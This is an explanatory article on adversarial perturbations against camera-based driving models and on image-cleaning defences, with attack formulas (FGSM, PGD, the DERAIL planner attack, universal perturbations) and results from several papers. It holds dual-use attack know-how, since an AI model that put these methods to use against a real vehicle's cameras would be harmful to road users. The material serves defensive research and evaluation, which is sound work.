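# Cleaning Camera Images to Defend Driving Models: Robustness and Accuracy on Clean Images

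## Driving from camera images, and what an adversarial image does to the planned path

A driving model is a neural network that turns images from a vehicle's cameras into a planned path, a steering angle or another quantity used for control, such as the distance to the car ahead. Someone who knows how the network works can make its output badly wrong by altering the pixels slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation and the altered image an adversarial example. Purification defences try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the driving model. In one common design, a second network, the cleaner, reconstructs each camera image and passes the result to the driving model. The cleaner also changes images that nobody has attacked, and the driving model may do worse on them. Almost every image a car records is clean,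 so the error the cleaner adds on clean images matters as much as the protection it gives.

### What a driving model takes in and puts out

*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2024) traces driving from camera images back to ALVINN, a three-layer network from the late 1980s, and to a 2016 network that mapped pixels from one front camera directly to steering commands. The models it attacks output a steering angle and an acceleration for each image.

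Many newer models output a path instead. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, draws on recorded real-world driving. According to *DriveDPO* (2025), a planner on NAVSIM receives eight camera images per frame and 1.5 seconds of history, and must predict eight waypoints (future vehicle positions) over the next four seconds.

Average displacement error, or ADE, measures how far such a path lies from a reference, usually the path the human driver took. For planned waypoints p₁ … p_T and reference waypoints q₁ … q_T,

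ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖p_t − q_t‖,

in metres. Final displacement error uses the last waypoint alone. For models that output a steering angle, the steering error is the absolute difference between two angles in degrees. The choice of reference matters here. Zhang and colleagues compare the output on the attacked image with the model's own output on the original, so their figures show how far the attack moved the steering, which equals the true error only where the model was right to begin with.

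A distance in metres is a poor guide to danger. Half a metre to the left is harmless on an empty road and a collision beside a parked lorry. The NAVSIM driving score therefore simulates what would happen. A controller drives a simple model of the car along the planned path for four seconds, and the simulator computes subscores between 0 and 1, which *NAVSIM* (2024) combines into the PDM Score, or PDMS:

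PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions and DAC for staying on the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the score, so leaving the drivable area brings it to zero. EP is progress along the route, TTC is a safe time to collision, and C is comfort. A planner that avoids collisions, stays on the drivable area, keeps its distance and drives comfortably but makes only 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.92.

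In this non-reactive simulation, the other cars repeat their recorded motion whatever the planner does, and the planner is not queried again during the four seconds. *BLUE* (2026) describes the result as closer to real driving quality than displacement error alone, but *S2Planner* (2026) cautions that it does not measure long drives in which other road users respond. Closed-loop simulation addresses this limitation by running the model again at every step. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on two such models, uses a driving score that multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions.

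ADE is also used in a related field, trajectory prediction, so the two are easy to confuse. A trajectory predictor forecasts where *other* road users will go from their recorded tracks. Its input is a list of positions, and an attacker misleads it by driving oddly, not by altering pixels. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* that training on attacked tracks improved performance under attack by 46% and reduced performance on clean data by 3%. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) lowered ADE under attack by averaging predictions over noisy copies of a track.

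### How an attacker computes the perturbation

The review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) defines the attacker's limit as a ball around the original image x, which contains every image x + δ for which ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget. Under the maximum norm, a common choice for images, ε limits the change to each colour value separately. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary digital image, about 3% of the range.

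Such small steps do damage because there are so many of them. Let L measure how bad the model's output is, for example how far the steering angle has moved. For a small δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x) · δ.

The last term is largest when every colour value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises L, which gives δ = ε · sign(∇L(x)). The gain is then ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, of which there are 4.32 million for a colour image of 900 × 1,600 pixels. This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

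The linear approximation holds only near x, so one full-sized step can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh each time:

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ))).

Here α is the step size, and Π clips the result back to the budget and to valid pixel values.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the label changes. A driving model outputs a steering angle instead, so the attacker maximises the difference between the angles predicted from the clean and altered images, and sets a threshold for success. Zhang and colleagues show an example in which changing pixel values by at most 2 out of 255 moved the predicted angle from 0.1° to 21°. Their own method computes a single perturbation for a whole driving video. Over 14 videos, it caused mean steering errors of 29.2° and 25.6° on two models, but only 3.54° on a third, MotionTransformer.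 That model also takes images of optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, which the attack did not alter. This may explain part of the difference.

In an adversarial patch attack, by contrast, the attacker can use any colours but can change only a small region of the image, and the patch is plainly visible.

### What the attacker can reach, and what the attacker knows

An attacker who alters the camera feed must get between the camera and the driving model, but can then change every pixel and fit the change to the exact frame. An attacker who alters the scene needs no access to the vehicle and instead puts a printed pattern on another car or beside the road. The pattern has to work from many distances and angles, so the attacker optimises it over random rotations, shifts and changes of scale.

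Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has its architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only see the model's outputs, or must build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the original.

What the attacker knows about a defence matters as much as what they know about the driving model. A defence-unaware attack targets the driving model alone and ignores the cleaner. An adaptive attack targets the whole defended system, typically by following gradients through both the cleaner and the driving model. An attack can have white-box access to the driving model without being adaptive, so a paper that reports results "under white-box PGD" may have tested only the defence-unaware case.

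### Four planners under attack

Many recent planners score a fixed list of candidate paths and output the one with the highest score, so a small perturbation can cause a large change of path. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attack four of these planners. DiffusionDrive refines and scores 20 candidates, while three versions of a planner called GTRS score 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. In each, an encoder turns the camera images into a feature map of the surroundings seen from above, and a learned scoring head rates every candidate from that map. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the planned path without a geometric check.

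A network that computes coordinates directly tends to shift its path gradually as the image changes, but one that picks the highest-scoring path from a list switches abruptly when another path's score becomes the highest. For example, if a path around a stopped van scores 0.41 and a path straight ahead scores 0.40, a perturbation that lowers the first score and raises the second by slightly more than 0.005 each makes the network select the path that hits the van.

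Let m be the margin between the safe candidate's score and a dangerous one's, let ΔZ be the change in the feature map, and let K be the most any score can move per unit of change in that map. The gap between the two scores can then close by at most 2K‖ΔZ‖, so no switch can occur while 2K‖ΔZ‖ < m. Above this threshold a switch is possible but not guaranteed, because K is a worst case. Bouzidi and colleagues call a change above the threshold sufficient for a switch, which their bound does not support.

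Picking the highest-scoring candidate path has no useful gradient, so the DERAIL attack replaces that path with an average of all candidates, weighted by a softmax of their scores, and runs PGD on the average. The loss rewards fast forward motion without sideways correction, drift towards the edge of the road, and abrupt braking. It needs no record of what the human driver did. The main test altered only the front camera's images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of 2/255, on half of NAVSIM's 136 test logs.

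| Planner | Score, clean | Score, attacked | Drop | Collision rate, clean | Collision rate, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.91 | 0.37 | 60.0% | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 0.78 | 0.16 | 80.1% | 11.3% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 0.83 | 0.22 | 72.9% | 9.5% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.83 | 0.50 | 39.8% | 7.9% | 25.8% |

(The paper's conclusion gives 60.4% as the highest collision rate, but in its results table that figure is the rate at which GTRS-DP left the road.)

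These are collisions in a four-second simulation where nobody brakes or swerves in response, so they are not estimates of crash rates on a road. They show that a barely visible change to one camera can make these planners propose a dangerous path. The reason some planners are more robust is less clear. Bouzidi and colleagues argue that a long list of candidates creates many small margins, yet GTRS-Dense has the longest list and lost the least. They attribute its robustness to its several safety-related scoring heads, but GTRS-Aug has the same kind of heads and lost 72.9%.

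The attacker's objective made a large difference. Ordinary PGD, which maximises the model's training loss, lowered DiffusionDrive's score by 15.9%, while DERAIL lowered it by 60.0% under the same budget. An attack that only scrambled the encoder's features did not lower it at all. A defence that passes a test against generic PGD may therefore have faced only a weak attack. Success rates can also mislead, because Bouzidi and colleagues count any fall in score as a success. By that standard, even a patch of random texture succeeded in 44.8% of cases on DiffusionDrive, although it lowered the average score by only 0.5%.

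Computing a perturbation took one to two seconds, which is too slow to make a new one for each frame while the car is moving. An attacker can instead prepare one perturbation in advance and add it to every frame. In a further test, this lowered DiffusionDrive's score by 41.9%, compared with 57.8% for perturbations fitted to each frame. It lowered GTRS-DP's score slightly more than the fitted perturbations did. Patches pasted digitally onto the nearest suitable vehicle had a weaker effect. They raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6% and GTRS-DP's only from 9.3% to 10.7%.

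Bouzidi and colleagues also tried simple filters on the attacked images. Spatial smoothing raised DiffusionDrive's score from 0.39 to 0.62, well below its 0.93 on clean images. On the GTRS planners, smoothing, added noise and colour changes changed the score by at most 0.06 and sometimes lowered it. A cleaner trained on road scenes might do better. Bouzidi and colleagues report no scores for filtered clean images.

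### The defended system and its four errors

Let x be a clean image, x* its attacked version, y the reference output and d the error measure, such as ADE. Let f be the driving model and g the cleaner, so the defended system outputs f(g(x)). An evaluation needs four numbers.

| | Without cleaner | With cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | d(f(x), y) | d(f(g(x)), y) |
| Attacked image | d(f(x*), y) | d(f(g(x*)), y) |

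The increase from left to right in the upper row shows how much the defense worsens results on clean images. In the lower row, the decrease from left to right is the harm that the defense prevents. Comparing the lower right with the upper left shows how much harm remains.

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) illustrates why the lower row is not enough. Its driving model estimates the distance to the car ahead, and its cleaner is a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. For cars within 20 metres, cleaning cut the average error under a strong variant of PGD from 34.45 to 4.98 metres, though an error of 5 metres is still serious at that range. When the disturbance was only mild random noise, cleaning could make the estimates worse. At longer distances, the average error after cleaning often turned negative,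 meaning the system placed cars too close. Positive and negative errors can cancel out, so an average near zero does not establish accuracy.

How much added error on clean images is tolerable depends on how common attacks are. If a fraction p of images is adversarial, and cleaning reduces the error by b on those images but increases it by c on the rest, then cleaning every image lowers the average error only when p·b > (1 − p)·c, that is, when p > c/(b + c). With b at 2 metres and c at 0.1 metres, both invented for illustration, attacks would have to affect almost 5% of all images. This is not a rule for deployment, because an average understates the harm of a rare crash, but it explains why an increase in error on clean images can still decide whether a cleaner is worth having, even when it is much smaller than the reduction on adversarial ones.

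The lower-right entry also depends on how the attacker chose x*. An adaptive attacker can use the perturbation computed against f alone, or any other within the same budget that does more harm to f(g(x)). The error measured under a defence-unaware attack is therefore a lower bound on the defended system's worst-case error under that budget.

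## How a reconstruction network learns to remove a perturbation

In the designs below, engineers train only the cleaner g and leave the weights of the driving model f fixed, so they can add a cleaner to an existing driving model.

### From training pairs to a cleaned frame

Researchers train the network g on pairs of images. To make each pair, they run an attack such as PGD on a clean image x, then use the attacked image x* as the input and x as the target output. They don't have to label anything, because they already have the clean image.

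The first half of the network, the encoder, is a stack of convolution layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Some of these layers also halve the height and width. The last halving leaves a coarse grid, called the bottleneck, with many numbers at each position that describe that part of the scene. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the grid step by step to the original image size. A loss function measures how far the output is from the target, and gradient descent adjusts the weights of both halves to reduce this loss over many thousands of pairs.

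At run time, each camera frame passes through g once, with no target or loss. The same weights process attacked and clean frames.

### Autoencoders trained only on clean images

An autoencoder is a network of this shape that learns to copy its input. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, used one to defend image classifiers and trained it without any attacked images. Their "reformer" minimises the average of

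‖g(x) − x‖²

over clean training images. The argument for it is geometric. Natural images occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrangements, and a small perturbation usually pushes an image off that surface. An autoencoder that has learned the surface should map the perturbed image to a natural image close by. Since training involves no attack, the defence is not tied to any particular one.

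The loss is the weakness, because a network that copies every input exactly has a loss of zero and removes nothing. The reformer therefore removes perturbations only to the extent that it cannot copy them. The version for handwritten digits has a bottleneck at half resolution, but the one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, has only three small convolution layers, which don't reduce the image's size.

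On the digits, MagNet's accuracy exceeded 99% under nine of ten attacks when the attacker did not know about the defence. That figure counts an attacked image as correctly handled whenever MagNet's separate detector rejects it, but rejection is of little use to a driving model, which still needs a path for that frame. Meng and Chen also found that an attack computed against the reformer succeeded every time, and *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) soon presented another attack.

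In *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer autoencoder only on clean photographs of vehicles. They placed it before YOLOv5, a network that draws boxes around objects, and disturbed the images with Perlin noise, a computer-generated texture made without using the model's gradient. They measured detection by mean average precision (mAP), which rises as the boxes match the true ones more often and more closely.

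| Images | mAP | mAP, loose match | mAP, tight match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.289 | 0.486 | 0.300 |
| Disturbed | 0.164 | 0.278 | 0.168 |
| Disturbed, then cleaned | 0.170 | 0.308 | 0.160 |

Cleaning helped the detector locate objects roughly but made it slightly worse at placing their edges. Song and colleagues attribute the worse edge placement to detail lost in compression. This is plausible, but a shortage of space cannot be the whole reason, because the autoencoder's compressed layer holds more numbers (1.28 million) than the image (480,000). Its pooling step keeps only the largest of every four neighbouring values, which discards some information about exact position. Song and colleagues did not run clean images through the autoencoder, which would have separated the effect of lost detail from that of leftover noise.

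### Why a bottleneck loses detail, and what a U-Net changes

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured this loss directly. They trained their cleaners on pairs of clean and attacked images made from 30,000 photographs in ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They generated 210,000 attacked images from these photographs, using one-step and multi-step gradient attacks on three classifiers with perturbation budgets between 1/255 and 16/255.

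The plain autoencoder halves the resolution four times, so each position in the bottleneck encodes a block of 16 × 16 pixels. The network must rebuild the whole image from these encodings, including the parts that needed no repair. Cleaning lowered the classifier's accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 58.3%. On images attacked with a budget of 4/255, the average pixel error rose from 0.0177 before cleaning to 0.0359 after it, so the cleaned images were further from the originals than the attacked images were.

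A U-Net keeps the encoder and decoder but adds skip connections, which carry the encoder's feature maps directly to the decoder layer of the same resolution. Fine detail then has a route around the bottleneck. Liao and colleagues also changed what the network predicts. It outputs an estimate n(x*) of the perturbation alone, and the cleaner subtracts this from its input:

g(x*) = x* − n(x*).

On a clean image, the correct estimate of the perturbation is zero everywhere, so the network no longer has to redraw the road, kerb and lane markings to preserve them. With this design, accuracy on clean images was 75.3%, a loss of 1.4 percentage points, compared with a loss of 18.4 points for the plain autoencoder.

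A reconstruction network with skip connections needs attacked images in its training data. If it were trained only on clean images, it could reach zero loss by always predicting a perturbation of zero, and it would then leave every attack in the image.

### Pixel loss and error amplification

Both of these cleaners minimised the pixel loss

L_pixel = ‖g(x*) − x‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the cleaned image and the original. By this measure the U-Net was far better than the plain autoencoder. Yet when the attack targeted the classifier at 4/255, accuracy after cleaning was only 20.0% with the U-Net and 51.4% with the autoencoder. At 16/255 the U-Net's 13.8% was slightly worse than no defence at all.

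To find out why, Liao and colleagues compared the classifier's internal responses to the original and the cleaned image, layer by layer. If f_l(x) denotes the responses at layer l, the relative disturbance there is

E_l = ‖f_l(g(x*)) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖.

Averaged over 30 images, the disturbance left after cleaning was small at the pixels but grew from layer to layer, and at the top layer it was close to that of the uncleaned attack. This effect is called error amplification. Random noise did not grow in this way.

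The linear approximation from the previous section shows how two cleaned images with the same pixel loss can affect the model very differently. Let r = g(x*) − x be what remains after cleaning. The model's error then rises by about ∇L(x) · r. Suppose all N entries of the gradient have size h and all entries of r have size η, so the pixel loss is the same whatever the signs in r. If those signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the sum is typically about √N·ηh. If they match the signs of the gradient, nothing cancels and the sum is N·ηh. For the camera image with 4.32 million colour values, the matching remainder raises the error about 2,000 times as much as the random one.

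A pixel-trained cleaner tends to leave the harmful kind of error, a weaker copy of the attack. Liao and colleagues plotted the predicted perturbation against the true one and found a slope below 1, which means that the cleaner removed only part of the attack. The remainder can still fool the classifier. Without any defence, the classifier scored 14.5% at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 14.4% at 16/255, so removing three quarters of a 16/255 perturbation might barely improve accuracy.

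### Training the cleaner through the model it protects

Liao and colleagues' remedy, the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), keeps the U-Net and replaces the pixel loss with

L_task = ‖f_l(g(x*)) − f_l(x)‖₁.

During training, the cleaned image and the original both pass through the fixed classifier. The loss compares the classifier's responses to them at a high layer, and its gradient runs back through the classifier into the cleaner. Leftover perturbation therefore adds a lot to the loss if the classifier would amplify it, and little if the classifier ignores it. Liao and colleagues tried comparing responses at the last convolution layer and at the logits, which are the class scores before conversion to probabilities. Neither version needs labels, but a third used the true labels with the ordinary classification loss.

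| Cleaner | Clean | Attack on the classifier, 4/255 | Same, 16/255 | Attack on another model, 4/255 | Same, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Autoencoder, pixel loss | 58.3% | 51.4% | 36.7% | 55.9% | 48.8% |
| U-Net, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| U-Net, feature loss | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| U-Net, logit loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
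| U-Net, label loss | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

With the same U-Net, the feature and logit losses gave about 54 to 55 percentage points higher accuracy than the pixel loss against attacks on the classifier itself, but only about 7 to 17 points higher against attacks on another model. Both also did less damage to clean images than the pixel loss, whereas the label loss did slightly more. However, these attacks were designed without accounting for the cleaner. Liao and colleagues call the attacks on the classifier "white-box" but concede in a footnote that "oblivious" is the proper term. Adaptive attacks later defeated HGD.

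The cleaned images were also noisier than the attacked ones. On average, the logit-trained cleaner subtracted more than the true perturbation, and it added patterns of its own that pushed the classifier towards the right answer. A person therefore cannot judge such a cleaner by looking at its output. The cleaner also worked with a classifier it was not trained with. Placed before a ResNet, it gave 71.7% accuracy at 16/255, close to the 72.9% from a cleaner trained with that ResNet. Another cleaner, trained on 750 of the classes, raised accuracy on the remaining 250 from 15.3% to 65.7%.

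### The same loss for a planned path

Liao and colleagues tested only classifiers, but the loss carries over to a model that plans a path. Let p_t(x) be the t-th of T waypoints that f plans from image x. The equivalent of the logit loss is

L_path = (1/T) · Σ ‖p_t(g(x*)) − p_t(x)‖.

This is the ADE between the path planned from the cleaned image and the path the same model planned from the original. It requires no record of what a human driver did. The counterpart of the label loss would replace p_t(x) with the human driver's waypoint q_t.

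Adding the same term for clean inputs, with g(x) in place of g(x*), directly limits how much the cleaner reduces accuracy on clean images. By the triangle inequality, the cleaner cannot raise the ADE on a clean image by more than the distance between the paths planned with and without it.

Planners that choose from a list of candidates need a different version of this loss, because picking the highest score gives no useful gradient. The loss can compare the scores s_k, as Σ |s_k(g(x*)) − s_k(x)|, or the feature map Z from which the planner computes them, as ‖Z(g(x*)) − Z(x)‖. The feature-map difference is the ‖ΔZ‖ of the previous section, so if the cleaner kept 2K‖ΔZ‖ below the margin m, the planner could not switch to the dangerous path for that image.

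Unlike a loss on the path alone, a loss on the feature map can also penalise a cleaner for erasing a pedestrian who is still too far away to affect the plan.

*Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Akhtar, Liu and Mian, 2017) also trains through a fixed model, using the model's final output. Its perturbation rectifying network learns to clean an image so that the classifier gives it the same label as before it was perturbed. The network has five residual blocks, each of which adds a learned correction to its input, and it works at full resolution throughout, with no bottleneck. About half of its training images were clean.

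It defends against universal perturbations, single patterns that work on almost any image, much like the one prepared in advance against DiffusionDrive. Computing these patterns is slow, so Akhtar and colleagues made 20 of each type for training and combined them at random into a set of 250. For testing, they added five others to half of 10,000 new images.

When every image was cleaned, the classifier GoogLeNet kept 95.6% to 97.0% of its accuracy on clean images. Cleaning images that had no perturbation sometimes lowered accuracy by 1 to 2%. A cleaner trained on perturbations limited in total size also worked on those limited per pixel, keeping 93.8% of the accuracy. Cleaners transferred less dependably between classifiers. CaffeNet, an older and simpler network, kept 95.1% with its own cleaner but 72.0% with GoogLeNet's.

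### DriveGuard, an early cleaner for driving scenes

*DriveGuard* (Kyrkou, Papachristodoulou and Theocharides, 2021) cleans images from a car's cameras before they reach a segmentation model, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. The model does not plan a path, so the results concern what the car recognises, not where it would go.

The cleaner has four encoder and four decoder layers. To save computation, the encoder uses separable convolutions, which filter each channel separately and then mix the channels. A separable 3 × 3 convolution from 64 channels to 64 has 4,672 weights, compared with 36,864 for an ordinary one. Two skip connections carry detail to the decoder. The full, spatio-temporal version also encodes the previous frame and merges the two streams at the third layer. Detail from the first layer comes only from the current frame, so that objects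 stay in their current positions.

The loss combines squared error with structural similarity (SSIM):

L = MSE + 0.1 · (1 − SSIM).

SSIM compares two images one small window at a time. For windows with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂,

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)),

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The value is 1 when the windows are identical, and it falls when brightness, contrast or pattern differ. One training image in four was clean, so that the network would also learn to leave good frames alone.

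Kyrkou and colleagues tested DriveGuard on Gaussian, speckle, salt-and-pepper and Poisson noise, and on randomly placed lines and blank regions. None of these distortions uses the model's gradient, so the results show how DriveGuard handles damaged images but not whether it would remove an adversarial perturbation. A network can amplify whatever remains of an adversarial perturbation far more than it amplifies random noise.

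DriveGuard's headline result is that segmentation of distorted images comes within 5 to 6% of the original model's performance on clean images, which fits the milder distortions. On simulated scenes, the model labelled 74.9% of pixels correctly when the images were clean and DriveGuard was not used. With DriveGuard, accuracy on noisy images stayed above 70%, except under extreme noise, when it stayed above 60%. The average over all noise levels was 67.9%. Applying DriveGuard to clean images left accuracy at 74.9%, whereas the plain autoencoder reduced it to roughly 60%.

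Their comparison of losses also supports Liao and colleagues' view that pixel error is a poor guide. With the same network, training on SSIM alone instead of squared error raised the squared error from 0.00165 to 0.00191, but it also raised the share of correctly segmented pixels from 57.1% to 61.2%.

Only the version that also received the previous frame as input could fill in blanked-out regions, even though all versions had trained on them. The current frame contains no information about what a blank region hides, but the previous frame may. The previous frame would probably stop helping if an attacker added the same perturbation to every frame, since both inputs would then contain it.

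### Attacks absent from training

A cleaner trained on attacked images may learn patterns specific to those attacks. Work from 2025 gives some idea of how well such a cleaner protects against other attacks.

On the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has 43 classes of sign, a convolutional autoencoder trained on pairs of attacked and clean images raised a classifier's accuracy by about 30% under PGD and 10% under FGSM at the perturbation budgets where it helped most. Even with this restoration, accuracy on attacked signs stayed below the classifier's 98.8% on clean signs. A second autoencoder, trained only on clean signs, flags an image as attacked when its reconstruction is poor, but it misses weak perturbations. Comparing the classifier's feature maps instead of pixels caught every attack at the largest budget, but also flagged about 70% of clean signs. The tests covered only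 FGSM and PGD, so they do not show whether the restoration works on other attacks.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense*, tested transfer more widely. They treat cleaning as translation from attacked images to clean ones. Their cleaner is a U-Net with added residual blocks, and it trains against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell cleaned patches from real ones. Its loss is

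L = L_GAN + 100 · L_pixel + L_perceptual.

L_GAN falls as the cleaned image becomes harder to tell from a real one. L_perceptual compares features, as HGD does, but takes them from VGG19, a standard image network, rather than from the protected model. This makes the cleaner less dependent on one model, but the loss then has no term that penalises the particular errors the protected model amplifies.

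The researchers trained six cleaners, each on a single attack, and tested each on the other attacks with a small perturbation budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The table gives the accuracy of the classifier, InceptionV3, with four of the cleaners. C&W searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, DeepFool steps just across the nearest boundary between classes, and AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which uses no gradients and alters square blocks of pixels.

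| Cleaner trained on | Clean | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaner | 76.8% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| FGSM | 74.8% | 71.4% | 67.4% | 54.6% | 70.3% |
| PGD | 76.4% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 27.8% | 73.8% |
| C&W | 75.7% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 61.9% | 72.7% |
| AutoAttack | 73.5% | 68.7% | 66.0% | 70.8% | 72.1% |

Cleaners trained on a single attack worked well against similar attacks but poorly against AutoAttack, where the PGD-trained cleaner recovered barely a third of the clean accuracy. AutoAttack's square blocks may be part of the reason, since they look unlike anything PGD produces. With a cleaner trained on all six attacks together, accuracy was 70.4% on AutoAttack and 76.1% on clean images. DeepFool was the only tested attack left out of that training, and every single-attack cleaner had already handled it well, so the combined cleaner's success against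 it is weak evidence about new attacks in general.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. Zhang, Yao and colleagues noticed that just saving an attacked image and reloading it notably improved accuracy, so some of the perturbations were already fragile. And on CIFAR-10, accuracy after an FGSM attack and cleaning was 94.6%, higher than the 89.6% on clean images without any defence. Restoring the original images could not by itself produce that increase. One possible cause is label leaking, which Liao and colleagues mention. An attack computed from the true label can leave traces of that label in the perturbation, and a cleaner could learn to exploit them.

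In all of these tests, the attack targeted only the classifier. To resist white-box attacks as well, *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (2019) proposes instead drawing the training pairs from iterative adversarial training of the autoencoder while the classifier stays fixed. Its experiments use handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, both far simpler than road scenes.

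The choice of training attacks may matter even more for a planner than for a classifier. DERAIL did far more damage to DiffusionDrive than ordinary PGD did, and a cleaner trained only on ordinary PGD would have had no examples of DERAIL's perturbations to learn from.

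## Why cleaning changes predictions on unattacked images, and how to limit the change

Training a cleaner on stronger attacks may help it remove perturbations like DERAIL's, but does not stop it from altering clean frames. Both the cleaner and the driving model affect how much an alteration shifts the output.

### The shift to first order

Let r = g(x) − x be the cleaner's reconstruction error on a clean image. When r is small,

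f(g(x)) − f(x) ≈ J(x) · r.

J(x) is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how much each output changes per unit change in each colour value. Each row covers one output and has an entry for every colour value in the image. A steering model has one output, so its J has a single row. A planner that outputs eight waypoints has 16 coordinates, so its J has 16 rows.

To first order, only the part of r that lies along those 16 rows moves the path. Pixel error gives equal weight to the millions of other directions, so it is a poor measure of how far the path will move. A cleaner can change much of the sky without moving the path, yet move it with a change too small to see. J also differs from model to model. Consistent with this, *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) found that the same kind of image disturbance had different effects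 on different driving tasks and models.

A shift in the output can move a prediction closer to the truth or further from it. If e is the error before cleaning and Δ is the shift, the squared error after cleaning is e² + 2eΔ + Δ². If e and Δ are uncorrelated and Δ averages zero, the middle term averages to zero and the mean squared error rises by the mean of Δ². In that case, the output can shift by much more than the error rises. For example, if the root-mean-square error rises from 0.70 to 0.75 metres, the typical shift is √(0.75² − 0.70²), or about 0.27 metres.

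### Details that a similarity score misses

Engineers often judge a reconstruction by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE) decibels for colour values between 0 and 1. A car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall, 80 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, covers about 27 × 22 pixels, or 0.04% of the image. If a cleaner replaced the car with road, changing each of its colour values by 50 out of 255, the PSNR would still be about 48 decibels. *AdvFilter* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) tested four cleaners for an image classifier, which reached only 30 to 32 decibels on clean images.

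The car doesn't have to vanish to cause trouble. A car of width W at distance D appears w = F·W/D pixels wide, where F is the focal length. A model that judged distance from this width alone would turn an error of δw pixels into a distance error of about

δD ≈ D² · δw / (F·W).

One pixel of blur at the car's edge then shifts the distance estimate by 0.2 metres at 20 metres, but by 3 metres at 80 metres. Distant lane markings are also vulnerable because they are only a few pixels wide. At 60 metres, a 15-centimetre line is 3 pixels across, narrower than one block in a bottleneck that encodes 8 × 8 or 16 × 16 pixel blocks.

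A cleaning network weakens faint details even when it has enough capacity to reproduce them. If it is trained on squared error, it learns to output the average of all the clean images that could have produced its input. Suppose a mark on the road is 10 brightness levels above the asphalt, and marks like it are lane paint in 70% of the training images and perturbation in the rest. The output that minimizes squared error is a mark only 7 levels brighter than the asphalt, so the network dims every real line that looks like this.

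Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) prove in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* that a restored image cannot in general have the lowest possible pixel distortion, the most natural appearance and the lowest classification error all at once. This conflict arises in cleaning because one network has to treat clean and attacked frames alike. If the input were certain to be clean, the network could avoid the conflict by copying it.

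*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) provides a direct measurement from ordinary driving video. The team, at the driver-assistance company comma.ai, passed the video through a standard image autoencoder that stores each block of 8 × 8 pixels as four numbers. A separate network then estimated the car's motion and lane-line positions. The table gives the network's mean absolute errors.

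| Output | Original video | After the autoencoder | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 0.464 m/s | 0.594 m/s | 28% |
| Turning rate (yaw) | 0.00211 rad/s | 0.00254 rad/s | 20% |
| Sideways speed | 0.0422 m/s | 0.0439 m/s | 4% |
| Lane-line position | 0.1585 m | 0.1600 m | 1% |

The same reconstruction barely affected one output but raised the error of another by more than a quarter. Speed predictions may suffer most because the network must infer speed from small movements between frames, and the autoencoder compresses each frame separately. The autoencoder was designed for compression, so a cleaner with skip connections might do less harm. *DriveLaW* (2025) reports noticeable artefacts, particularly in scenes with fast motion, from a video autoencoder with heavier compression, which shrinks height and width by a factor of 32.

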